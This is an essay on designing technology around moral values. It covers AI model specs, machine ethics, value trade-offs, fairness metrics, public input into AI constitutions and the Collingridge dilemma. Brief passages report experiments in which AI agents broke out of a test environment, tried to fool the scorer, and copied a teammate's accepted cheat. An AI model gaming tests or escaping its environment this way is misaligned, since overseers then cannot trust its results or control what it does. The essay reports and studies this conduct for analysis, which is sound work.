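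Anthropic wants its models to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", while OpenAI regards faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. Of Gabriel's six targets for alignment, OpenAI leans towards intentions and Anthropic towards values.

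OpenAI's worry is reasonable, but a chain of command still requires moral judgment. Someone has to decide who belongs in the chain, in what order, and which requests the model should refuse no matter who makes them.

Neither list of values determines how much of one value to give up for another, which the manager had to decide when she chose a weight for calls. Well-chosen examples could help, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. If every consideration in an example points the same way, the example can't show which matters more.

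It is also hard to tell how much these documents improve behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Both companies' newest models have low cheating rates, but this could be because explaining principles works or because the companies trained them harder against cheating. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the rules and the reasons for them and one with only the rules, and compare them in situations that neither the rules nor the training covered.

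### Building moral reasoning into machines

The third response is machine ethics, which tries to give machines moral capacities of their own so that they keep their behaviour within moral limits. It is no longer clearly distinct from the previous approach, since a model that weighs written principles in an unfamiliar case does much of what machine ethicists hoped machines would do.

An old objection is that nobody can fully codify morality. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone turns a moral outlook into rules, applying the rules mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe compassion, for example, as a standing disposition, which involves what an agent would do across a wide variety of circumstances, and no list of compassionate acts would cover them all. If machines can only follow rules, the objection goes, they will always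 get some moral cases wrong that a good person would get right.

If morality can't be codified, the first premise of the incompleteness argument is permanently true, and more effort won't complete the list. But the objection is much stronger against machines that follow handwritten moral rules than against machines that learn. A language model picks up patterns from an enormous number of human examples, not from a complete theory of compassion, and people presumably acquire much of their moral sense from examples too. A trained network is in a sense still a very long set of rules, but McDowell's point concerns principles that people could write down and apply, which the numbers inside a network are not.

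The objection still poses a problem for testing. If no list of rules captures good moral judgment, no list of test cases can prove that a system has it. This is one reason to keep some hard constraints, which are crude but comparatively easy to test.

Van de Poel (2023) makes two objections to machine ethics in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*. The first is that artificial moral intelligence is very far off, partly because we don't fully understand what human moral capacities consist of. The second is that even a machine with good moral capacities would have unintended consequences, and might well add to them.

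His reasoning for the second depends on why technologies have unintended consequences. Sometimes designers don't take enough care. But sometimes nobody could have known what would happen, and sometimes the outcome still depends on what other people and systems will do. A conscientious machine could predict such outcomes no better than a conscientious engineer. Adding moral reasoning also makes the system more complex and its parts more interdependent, which leaves it more vulnerable to surprises. For instance, the clinic's program might decide that the sickest patients deserve longer appointments, and inadvertently disrupt a rota that the nurses had arranged around their children's school hours. Van de Poel would rather have people keep the system's development correctable.

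Some of van de Poel's 2023 assumptions about AI are now out of date. He thought we had more reason to worry about AI systems that weren't intelligent enough for their tasks than about ones that became too intelligent, and he didn't think it realistic to worry about machines surpassing us in the foreseeable future. The agents that broke out of a test environment and looked for ways to fool its scorer did not fail for lack of ability. His claim that moral intelligence is very far off is also out of date, at least if it concerns what systems can do. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized a conflict between passing a test and obeying a rule, and reported it every time. Whether it understood anything the way a person does is a separate question, but its developers got that behaviour without needing a theory of human moral capacities.

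His second objection holds up better, though the evidence supports only part of it. Vaid's AI reviewer caught wrongdoing almost perfectly, yet a third of the agents who saw the cheats it had rejected went on to cheat. So adding a good reviewer to a system may not be enough to prevent wrongdoing. Van de Poel's stronger claim would require evidence that the reviewer made matters worse, and the experiment provides none.

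He also expected the surprises to come mainly from systems that adapt themselves over time. The agents in Vaid's experiments were released models whose weights (the numbers set during training) were fixed, so they weren't adapting in that way. Yet the same model cheated 7% of the time alone and 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. A developer who tested it only by itself would not have seen this increase.

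## Conflicting values and whose values count

Even designers who could state all their values would have to decide what to do when no design serves every one. The Dutch had to make such a decision after the North Sea broke through many dikes in the province of Zeeland in 1953 and killed more than 1,800 people.

### The Oosterschelde barrier

The government's response, the Delta plan, included a dam to close off the Oosterschelde (Eastern Scheldt), an estuary in the south-west of the country. From the late 1960s, environmental groups opposed the dam because the estuary would lose its salt water and tides, and with them a valuable ecosystem. Fishermen feared for their livelihoods. According to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, water sports enthusiasts also objected. Opponents suggested raising the dikes around the estuary instead.

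In 1972, a group of students from Delft and Wageningen proposed another option as a study assignment, a barrier that would normally let the tide through but could close when a flood threatened. Engineers eventually built such a barrier. Doorn (2018) recalls in *Values in water* that Queen Beatrix declared Zeeland safe when it was completed in 1986.

Van de Poel uses the case to illustrate value conflict, which occurs when two values favour different options and neither trumps the other. If safety trumped ecology, the smallest gain in safety would outweigh any damage to the estuary, and the Dutch could simply have built the dam.

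The barrier eased the conflict between safety and ecology but didn't remove it. Van de Poel ranks the dam as the safest option and the worst for ecology, higher dikes as the best for ecology and probably the least safe, and the barrier between them on both counts. Someone still had to decide that the dam's extra safety wasn't worth the loss of the estuary.

### Prices, thresholds and new definitions

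Cost-benefit analysis is one way to make such decisions. It converts every gain and loss into money and recommends the option with the greatest net benefit. For the Oosterschelde, this would have required putting a price on both the ecosystem and safety. The economist Jan Tinbergen, who analysed the costs and benefits of the Delta plan in 1959, treated safety as something that money can't measure and left ecology out.

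Economists can ask people how much they would pay to preserve a piece of nature, but people name a lower sum than the compensation they would want for losing it. The estimated value also depends on the discount rate, which reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. At 1% a year, a loss of €1 million a century from now counts as about €370,000 today. At 4%, it counts as about €20,000. An analyst can make the permanent loss of an estuary look serious or trivial by choosing a lower or higher rate.

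Doorn argues that values such as safety, health and ecology are incommensurable, meaning no single standard can measure them all. Maximizing a total can also hide that some losses are irreversible. These are good reasons to distrust the totals, but refusing to set a price doesn't avoid the trade-off. The Dutch accepted some extra risk of flooding for the sake of the estuary when they chose the barrier over the dam, whether or not anyone calculated the risk.

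Designers can avoid putting a price on each value by setting a minimum threshold for each and accepting any option that meets them all. The ban on CFCs in the 1990s forced refrigerator makers to replace their coolant. Coolants with more hydrogen atoms break down sooner in the atmosphere but are more flammable. The engineers McLinden and Didion had defined a range of coolants they considered acceptable in toxicity, flammability and atmospheric lifetime. Of the main candidates, only HFC-134a fell within it.

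Thresholds can leave designers with several acceptable options or with none. They can also give strange results near the cutoff. Designers would have to reject a coolant that narrowly misses the safety threshold in favor of one that narrowly meets it, even if the first were far better for the climate. Thresholds are easiest to defend when they mark a moral obligation, such as a level of flood protection that a government owes to everyone living behind a dike.

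Environmental groups rejected HFC-134a because it contributes far more to global warming than flammable coolants do. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and the German certification body TÜV approved the refrigerator as safe. Other European manufacturers then switched to coolants such as propane and isobutane. They could do this because they had respecified safety, replacing the requirement that the coolant not burn with a requirement that the refrigerator be very unlikely to explode.

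This was an improvement, because people cared whether the coolant could burn only because it might hurt someone. Respecification is more suspicious when it drops something people did care about. A car that won't start until the driver has fastened the seat belt protects drivers' lives but restricts their freedom. Its designers could remove the conflict on paper by defining freedom as the ability to make responsible choices, but a driver who wanted to decide for himself still couldn't. *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel, 2012) quotes a related warning from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that people who revise a moral code to avoid dilemmas always make it less demanding.

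### Moral overload and invention

People are morally overloaded when they have several obligations and cannot meet them all. Van den Hoven and colleagues take this idea from the economist Timur Kuran. The moral opportunity set contains every feasible option that meets all the relevant moral thresholds, and in overload this set is empty. Even a justified choice then leaves a moral residue, an unfulfilled duty about which people typically feel guilt or regret.

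Van den Hoven and colleagues think that this residue gives people a reason to change the situation. They rely on the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus's principle that we ought to act so that, if we ought to do each of two things, we can do both. They conclude that engineers have a responsibility to make this possible through their inventions. Their simplest example is a parent who feels obliged to attend the neighbours' housewarming party but has to look after a baby and can't find a babysitter. A baby monitor lets the parent do both.

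Invention is the most attractive way to deal with a value conflict when it works, because nobody has to give anything up. But it may take years, and a new technology can create conflicts of its own. Nuclear power may help reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but it leaves radioactive waste to future generations. Prenatal tests present parents with a choice about abortion they would not otherwise face.

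Hoping for an invention can also distract people from a social remedy. As a student, Doorn wanted to design an Oosterschelde-style barrier for the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh, but learned that stopping commercial forestry upstream could do far more to prevent floods.

For conflicts between moral values, van de Poel recommends combining the methods. Designers should first rule out options that violate clear moral obligations, then try to invent better options, and only then trade values off among the acceptable designs. This order seems sensible because it protects what people are owed before any trade-offs are made. If no design meets all the obligations, he suggests asking whether to make the product at all.

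### A conflict in the meaning of fairness

Sometimes the obstacle is mathematical, and engineers can't invent their way around it. Take the tax office that trains a program to pick out returns for extra scrutiny. Suppose it serves two districts, Northside and Southside, with 1,000 taxpayers each. In Northside, 50% of them have underpaid, and in Southside, 20% have. The tax office might reasonably want three things to be equal across the districts:

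- the share of flagged people who have in fact underpaid;
- the share of underpayers whom the program catches;
- the false alarm rate, which is the share of honest taxpayers whom it flags.

Suppose the program achieves 80% on each of the first two measures in both districts. The false alarm rates then follow by arithmetic:

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Underpayers | 500 | 200 |
| Underpayers caught (80%) | 400 | 160 |
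| People flagged, if 80% of flags are right | 500 | 200 |
| Honest people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Honest taxpayers | 500 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

An honest taxpayer in Northside is four times as likely to be flagged as an honest taxpayer in Southside.

The same steps give a general formula. Let *p* be the share of people who have underpaid, *c* the share of underpayers caught and *v* the share of flags that are right. Out of *N* people, the program catches *cpN* underpayers. Since these make up a share *v* of everyone it flags, it flags *cpN*/*v* people in total, and *cpN*(1 − *v*)/*v* of them are honest. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* honest people gives:

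false alarm rate = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *c* and *v* are the same in both districts but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must also differ. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017 in a study of programs that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes.

A more accurate program narrows the gap, but the ratio stays the same. If both 80% figures rose to 95%, the false alarm rates would be 5% and 1.25%, which is still four to one. The conflict disappears only if the two districts underpay at the same rate or the program raises no false alarms at all. (It also disappears if the program catches nobody, but then there is no point in having it.)

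The tax office can equalize the false alarm rates, but it has to give up something else. If it lets the Southside rate rise to 20%, it will flag 160 honest people there as well as the 160 underpayers, so only half of its Southside flags will be right. If it instead brings the Northside rate down to 5% and keeps 80% of flags right, it will catch only 100 of the 500 underpayers there.

So no one can check whether the program is fair until someone has decided which of these measures matters. The result doesn't prove that fairness is impossible, because fairness may not require all three. If a flag leads only to a polite letter, honest taxpayers have little to complain about, and catching underpayers equally often may matter more. If a flag freezes someone's bank account, an honest person in Northside can reasonably object to running four times the risk because of what her neighbours do.

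The tax office should also check where its figures come from. If it has audited Northside more thoroughly in the past, part of the difference between 50% and 20% may reflect its own choices, as with the arrest records that police used to predict crime.

### Principles that people can accept as fair

Honest taxpayers in Northside may well disagree with the tax office about which measure matters. Gabriel argues that with powerful AI, the central task is to find principles that people can accept as fair despite such disagreements, rather than to work out who is right. He doubts that any existing moral theory contains the whole truth, since the leading ones all have strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leave too much undecided. Even if someone did find the true theory, they probably couldn't convince everyone else with evidence and reason alone, because reasonable people hold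 different beliefs about value. Building a powerful technology around one moral doctrine would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it, which Gabriel thinks could lead to domination.

This argument doesn't assume that there is no moral truth. It also doesn't require people to agree about morality in general, because they can accept the same principle for different reasons. A religious fisherman might want to protect the Oosterschelde because God created it, and a secular biologist because of its wildlife. The philosopher John Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus.

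Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis for such a consensus, because they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid harming people and don't determine which goals a technology should pursue. Rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

Gabriel also cites a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 published codes of AI ethics. The codes converged on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy) but differed substantially in how they interpreted them. The tax office example shows how much people who all endorse "fairness" can disagree about what it means. Companies had produced the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

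Gabriel also proposes asking what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. He expects that they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. On a strong version of this idea, AI wouldn't count as aligned until it benefited the world's worst-off people. Behind the veil, people wouldn't know whether they were honest taxpayers in Northside, so they would have reason to care how much harm a false alarm does. But they might still disagree about how much risk to accept.

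One objection is that Gabriel's approach imposes a moral view, because it starts from the idea that people are free and equal. Someone who believes that women should obey men will not accept that starting point. The approach is not neutral, but every way of choosing principles excludes some moral views, and this one mainly excludes those that would deny other people a say.

Moral error is a harder problem. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may do the same. But a fair procedure can also endorse an injustice. People can recognize this only if they have some view about which principles are right, even though Gabriel gives good reasons for not imposing such a view on others through technology.

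Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, use similar reasoning to criticize two popular views about alignment: that AI should be aligned with human intentions, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither view gives enough guidance to systems that work in many domains and affect several parties. They also think supporters of these views don't take seriously the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects.

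Suppose a landlord uses an AI assistant to choose one tenant from twenty applicants. The assistant can do what the landlord intends, help him and avoid lying to anyone. It still has to disappoint nineteen people, and the instruction to "be harmless" doesn't determine which ones. If an applicant asks why the assistant ranked her below someone else, the landlord's preference may not be a reason she could be expected to accept.

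In an abstract for a talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel proposes aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes. This would give the applicant a better answer if the process took account of tenants as well as landlords. But people also disagree about what makes a process fair.

### Adding up preferences or deciding together

A simple proposal is to collect everyone's preferences and combine them. But suppose that three residents of Zeeland rank the options for the Oosterschelde like this:

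| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Dam | Barrier | Dikes |
| Bram | Barrier | Dikes | Dam |
| Cor | Dikes | Dam | Barrier |

Two of the three prefer the dam to the barrier, two prefer the barrier to the dikes, and two prefer the dikes to the dam. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. These include that no single person may dictate the result, and that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. Van de Poel argues, in a handbook chapter summarized by the Delft Design for Values Institute, that the theorem also affects designers who try to rank designs by several values, with each value taking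 the place of a voter.

People can avoid Arrow's result by considering how strongly each person prefers an option, but they then need a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. A total can also hide who bears the costs. If a project gives 900 people €10 each and costs 100 others €80 each, the net gain is €1,000, but the 100 may still have a justified complaint.

Participation, unlike aggregation, lets people give each other reasons, change their minds and suggest new options. A poll that offered only the dam or the dikes could not have produced the barrier. Gabriel adds that endorsement through a vote or public discussion gives a principle a legitimacy that a good argument alone can't. He thinks such endorsement may be unnecessary for weak systems but important for ones that make decisions on a national or international scale.

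Some contractualists look for norms that people with diverse interests would endorse, without necessarily asking them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind by Levine and colleagues, in which an AI system would anticipate counterarguments from the people it affects. This could be useful when there is no time to consult anyone. But the philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that justification requires actual discussion with those affected. Current language models also simulate such discussions poorly on contested ethical questions, and a simulated participant may fail to mention something that a real one would.

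### A constitution from the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public could supply a chatbot's principles. The researchers came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes through Polis, an online platform that identifies groups of people who vote alike. The researchers removed unsuitable statements, selected those with broad support across the groups, and edited them into a constitution. They trained one model on this constitution and another on principles written by Anthropic.

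The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public one emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed about equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When users raised contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer.

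The experiment is good evidence that developers can use public input without making a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that public input reduces bias, because it compared only one public constitution with one company's. A different group of experts might have achieved the same result by emphasizing impartiality. The tests also didn't measure whether people who disliked the outcome considered the process fair. Participants could influence the result by voting on each other's statements, but they couldn't reply to them, which limited discussion.

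The researchers left out statements that divided the groups, which made a constitution easier to produce but avoided the most difficult disagreements. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarizes an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fall short where reasonable people disagree. They argue that these methods give us neither enough reason to believe a controversial output is right nor the political legitimacy to impose it. A chatbot can sometimes avoid the problem by presenting several views and letting the user decide, but the tax office's program has to use some rule for choosing whom to flag.

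### Majorities, outsiders and companies

The majority may use a public process to impose its values on everyone else. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, regard illegitimate coercion as a serious challenge for democratic approaches, but they don't think leaving the decision to moral experts is sufficient either, so they favour combining expert judgement with public participation. One way to do this would be to use thresholds again, letting the public choose among designs but not vote away anyone's basic rights. Someone would still have to decide which rights to protect, and a majority might dispute the list. But many countries already have constitutions that limit what majorities can do, so people have more experience of drawing up such lists than of asking experts to settle every moral question.

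Open processes also tend to favour people who know how to use them. Doorn describes a highly educated neighbourhood in Nijmegen where the city had planned to build on the site of a demolished swimming pool. The residents had enough legal knowledge to submit a well-documented appeal at the right time, and they knew how to get municipal subsidies. They got a park, which absorbs heavy rain and cools the area in hot weather. Residents of a poorer neighbourhood might have needed a park more but been less able to get one.

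Organizers can reduce this bias by selecting participants at random, paying them for their time and giving them access to advisers. They should also include people who don't use the product. Participatory design traditionally treats future users as co-designers, which would leave out the landlord's rejected applicants, who never used his assistant. Animals and people not yet born still couldn't take part. Someone could speak for them, but they couldn't object if that person represented them badly.

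In practice, companies make many of these decisions, including which principles to give their models and whether to consult anyone. Anthropic later added one principle from the public experiment, on respect for disability rights, to its constitution for Claude 3, but it was not obliged to adopt any of them.

A company could reply that it understands its product better than the public does and that dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. Competition does give customers some influence, but it gives much less to the applicant whose landlord chose the assistant or the taxpayer whose government bought the program. Steingrüber and Baum call for institutional safeguards against monopolies in AI, which would help customers more than these people. The applicant and the taxpayer need a right to challenge the rule applied to them, and someone with the authority to make the landlord or the tax office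 change it.

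## Control when effects and values change after design

A taxpayer's right to challenge a tax office's program has little effect once the office has organized the rest of its work around that program, because changing it would mean retraining staff, rewriting other software and reopening old cases. The program would have been easy to change before anyone used it, but nobody knew then what was wrong with it.

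### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge turned this predicament into a general argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Croy (1996) reconstructs in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about those effects, present or future, and be able to change the technology. Early in its development they can change it, but they don't know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so (the knowledge horn of the dilemma). By the time they can see the consequences, controlling the technology has become expensive and slow (the power horn).

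Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they couldn't have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today those problems are obvious, but changing how we design and use cars is hard. One reason is what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on an established one, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that an established technology attracts groups with an interest in keeping it, and they obstruct control.

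Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe further obstacles that Collingridge identified. Competing firms or countries may work on improving the same design and stop looking for alternatives. Large projects are slow to build and tie up a lot of capital, so mistakes are found late and cost a great deal. Experts can also prolong ignorance needlessly. In the 1930s, for example, one leading authority's findings came to determine the limit for safe exposure to lead, and the limit was wrong. The knowledge horn of the dilemma is therefore partly about power too, since it matters who does the research.

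In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) find that Collingridge's argument rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The first is that a technology has an early and a late phase, though Collingridge isn't very specific about which is which. The second is that the knowledge needed for control consists of factual forecasts, and the third is that control comes from outside, for instance from politicians.

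Each assumption is open to doubt. Croy points out that people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the car in 1908, so ignorance is a matter of degree. Liebert and Schmidt argue that much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, which people can debate before they know the consequences. Once a company announces software for identifying strangers in a crowd, for example, the public knows enough to start debating it. The people who develop a technology can also change its course from within.

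Their power has limits, though. Suppose one of several leading AI companies delays training its next model for six weeks to work on safety, although nothing has gone wrong. It is acting before it has clear evidence of harm, which people can seldom do, according to the knowledge horn. But if its rivals carry on, dangerous capabilities may arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

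Six more weeks of work might make the company's own system safer even if the field barely slows down. The case still illustrates the power horn, because a company can have a great deal of control over its own product but very little over the technology. In AI, Collingridge's two phases also seem to overlap, since people still disagree about what the dangers are while competition has already made it hard to slow down.

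### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge thought that better forecasting was hopeless, so his remedy addresses the difficulty of changing a technology once it is entrenched. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does little damage before they fix it. Many small power stations are better in this respect than a few huge ones, although they give up some economies of scale. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money.

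Flexibility usually costs extra. Suppose a town is buying electricity meters that report each household's consumption every few minutes. Sealed meters cost €10 million, and meters with a replaceable communications module cost €11 million. Residents may later realize that the readings show when they are out, and demand a change. Replacing the sealed meters would then cost €8 million, while replacing the modules would cost €2 million. The flexible meters cost €1 million more at the start and save €6 million if the town has to change them, so they are cheaper on average if the chance of a change is greater than one in six.

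Croy mainly objects that nobody can do this calculation early on, when Collingridge's advice is supposed to help. In 1908, people had neither the foresight nor the means to monitor air pollution from cars, so they couldn't have worked out what monitoring would cost. The mistakes may also turn out to be trivial. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, choosing a faster and less flexible path can be reasonable.

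Collingridge was only partly right to hold that people can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system alone. The manufacturer can tell the town what a new module costs, but not how likely residents are to object. The town only has to judge whether that chance is above or below one in six, and previous disputes about privacy may be enough for that. Where people know too little even for a rough judgement, Croy recommends developing several alternatives and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

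### Three sources of unintended consequences

Whether people could have foreseen a harm depends on why it happened. Van de Poel distinguishes three sources of unintended consequences:

- lack of due care, when designers or users could have anticipated the effect but didn't take the trouble;
- ignorance, when nobody could reasonably have known about it;
- indeterminacy, when there was not yet anything to know, because the outcome depended on later events or choices.

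A manufacturer that sells a car without testing its brakes has not taken due care. In 1908, it was partly indeterminate how far the car would reshape cities, because that depended on where millions of people would later decide to live. Real cases can be hard to classify. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) mentions studies which found that wind turbine noise can harm the health of people living nearby. The designers may have had no way of knowing this, or they may not have asked the neighbours.

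Careful design mainly helps with the first source. Van de Poel argues that AI systems make the other two worse because they contain artificial agents that can adapt without human interference. Such a system's later behavior depends partly on what it encounters in use, and its designers may not be able to list the possibilities. He adds that they wouldn't need to design it to learn if they could predict how it would develop.

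That last argument is weaker than it seems. Nobody can predict which phrases a spam filter will learn to block next year, but its makers may be fairly confident that it will still block spam. Control depends on whether the unpredictable effects include anything people care about. The filter might start blocking legitimate messages in a minority language because few of its users write in it, and its makers could be right that it would still block spam without foreseeing this.

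### The pill and sexual morality

A technology can also change the values by which people judge it. When the contraceptive pill reached the Netherlands in the early 1960s, sexual morality there was conservative. Over the following decades, people became much more accepting of sex outside marriage and of homosexuality. In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) uses this case to distinguish a change in what people value from a change in what is valuable.

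The first kind of change clearly took place, and the pill seems to have contributed to it indirectly. Condoms had made casual sex less risky for centuries without causing a sexual revolution. But Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe earlier contraceptives, because these were unreliable and the doctors didn't want to add to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable, and using it was less taboo because a woman could also take it for medical reasons or without planning to have sex. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women used it. There is some evidence that people's private values had started to shift before the pill arrived, in which case part of its effect was to make it easier to act on values they already had.

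Van de Poel doubts that the second kind of change took place. It would require that some sexual conduct really was wrong before the pill and became acceptable afterwards, and he sees no obvious factor that could have made the difference. The pill's reliability could be such a factor. If casual sex was wrong partly because it risked conceiving a child whom nobody was ready to look after, a reliable contraceptive removed much of the objection. Even then, the underlying value, concern for the child, would be the same, and only what it required of people would have changed.

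People also experienced the change brought by the contraceptive pill in very different ways, and an average of their attitudes would hide most of these differences. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, describe American students who were troubled by what the pill implied about their own attitudes to casual sex, and doctors who disagreed about whether prescribing it was medicine. Many black women distrusted birth control programmes because of a history of white control over black sexuality, but also had to contend with black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

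### Google Glass and privacy

In 2013, Google introduced Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display. At the time, people commonly understood privacy as control over one's information, and by that standard the designers had to give people control over their data. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions of the device to see how people gave privacy new meanings.

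According to Nickel and colleagues, the practices that came with Google Glass didn't fit the usual definition of privacy. New conceptions of privacy emerged alongside it, concerned with things like being in public, making memories and building an identity. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of a dinner where one person is wearing Glass and the others may feel uncomfortable even if it isn't recording. A design team could have met every data requirement and still have produced something that people experienced as an invasion of privacy.

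This was not obviously a new value. People may always have disliked sitting opposite a camera but never needed to mention it when they talked about privacy. Either way, the designers' old definition of privacy was no longer good enough, and this became clear only once the device existed.

Kudina and Verbeek present their method as a modest form of anticipation. Studying people's reactions while few have the device could ease the Collingridge dilemma, because there is already some evidence and the design is still fairly easy to change. But people who discuss gadgets online are not representative of the public, and first reactions may fade as people get used to a product.

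### Whether later approval counts as success

If the discomfort fades, that doesn't by itself show that the product is good, because the product may have helped to produce the approval, as in the process Winner called reverse adaptation. Collingridge described a similar circle in energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow, so they expand the supply as a precaution. Consumers adjust by using more energy, which makes the forecast appear correct.

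An employer might put cameras in the staff break room and find that 80% of staff object in the first year but 80% approve five years later. Approval may have risen because thefts stopped and staff learned that nobody watched the recordings without a good reason. Or it may have risen because the people who minded most found other jobs and the rest stopped having private conversations at work. The survey results would be the same in both cases, but they would count in favour of the cameras only in the first.

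The answers might not even be sincere. Van de Poel borrows the idea of pluralistic ignorance from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who observed that everyone in a group can privately reject a norm and still follow it because each thinks the others believe in it. Employees who each think their colleagues like the cameras may all keep their objections to themselves.

Van de Poel distinguishes whether people in fact go along with a technology (social acceptance) from whether it is morally acceptable. He suggests that a change in people's values is justified when it is a change in their justified beliefs about what is valuable, for example because they have new information or experience. People's later approval of a technology therefore carries some weight, but how much depends on what led them to approve.

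Judging a technology only by the values people held before it arrived would not be neutral either. The sexual morality of 1963 was not a fair standard for the pill, since many women had good reasons to reject that morality. Designers would do better to record the original objections and check later whether anyone has answered them. If the staff objected that managers would use the recordings to punish people for grumbling, the employer should find out whether that happened, not just whether people still complain.

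### Flexible designs, trials and meta-values

Since designers can't foresee every change in values, van der Weij and colleagues recommend products that can cope with some of them. People can alter an adaptable product, such as an app with settings. A product that is flexible in use stays the same but can serve different priorities, like a thermostat that people can adjust by hand when they start to care more about saving energy. A value-robust design remains good enough even if people rank or understand the values differently over time.

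Van der Weij and colleagues suggest finding a value-robust design by choosing the one that scores best on average across several possible sets of values. But the design with the best average may not be good enough on every set. Suppose one design for a home speaker scores 9, 9 and 0 out of 10 on three sets of values, and another scores 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, 6 against about 5.7, but it would fail completely if the third set prevailed. Requiring a minimum score on each set would fit the idea of robustness better.

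Flexibility can conflict with safety. Some chain saws run only while the user presses both the rear handle and a separate switch, which makes it much harder to saw off a hand by accident. Van de Poel thinks the added safety justifies the lost freedom in this case. But he generally wants systems to leave some room for people to intervene in ways their designers didn't plan, even if this allows some misuse, because otherwise no one could correct a system that develops unexpectedly.

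He also regards the introduction of any new technology as an experiment on society. Whether the experiment is acceptable depends partly on how people conduct it. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend starting on a small scale, since a large-scale introduction can be risky and hard to reverse.

Small trials are much better at revealing effects that a single device can have, such as one pair of Google Glass disrupting a dinner, than effects that depend on how many devices are in use. A trial of fifty cars in 1908 might have shown that cars frighten horses, but it wouldn't have revealed smog. Expanding a trial in stages helps if the organizers decide beforehand what would make them stop. But each stage also gives more people a reason to keep going, so the effects of scale appear just as stopping becomes harder.

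For systems that keep changing after release, van de Poel proposes meta-values that constrain how they may develop. His candidates include reversibility, transparency and accountability. To make changes reversible, a system could store earlier versions of itself for people to restore. If a fault appeared, transparency about the system's development would help people choose a version from before the fault and prevent it from recurring. Accountability would require someone to answer for how the system had been allowed to change. Van de Poel wants to build these values in as hard constraints so that the system can't lose them as it adapts. He considers them necessary for keeping its development under meaningful human control.

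He leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and is more likely to change. But views on transparency may vary in much the same way. A full record of how a system learned could include personal data about the people it learned from, and ideas about privacy change, as Glass showed. There is a stronger case for keeping reversibility on the list permanently, because it lets people undo their other mistakes.

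### When going back is expensive

Van de Poel requires only that people can reverse the system's own development, since he thinks it unrealistic to demand that all its consequences be reversible. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program gradually learns to put off patients who often miss appointments, and the staff notice after six months. They can restore the old version in an afternoon, but they can't undo the months that patients spent waiting. The old version also lacks everything useful that the program has learned since, such as how to schedule for a ward that opened in the meantime.

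Rolling back a program therefore gets harder the longer people wait, even when the software makes the switch itself simple. A hospital that has stored every version may still hesitate to return to an earlier one, for the same reasons that people hesitate to redesign a city around fewer cars. The hospital could limit this difficulty by checking the program often and practising the switch before it needs to make it.

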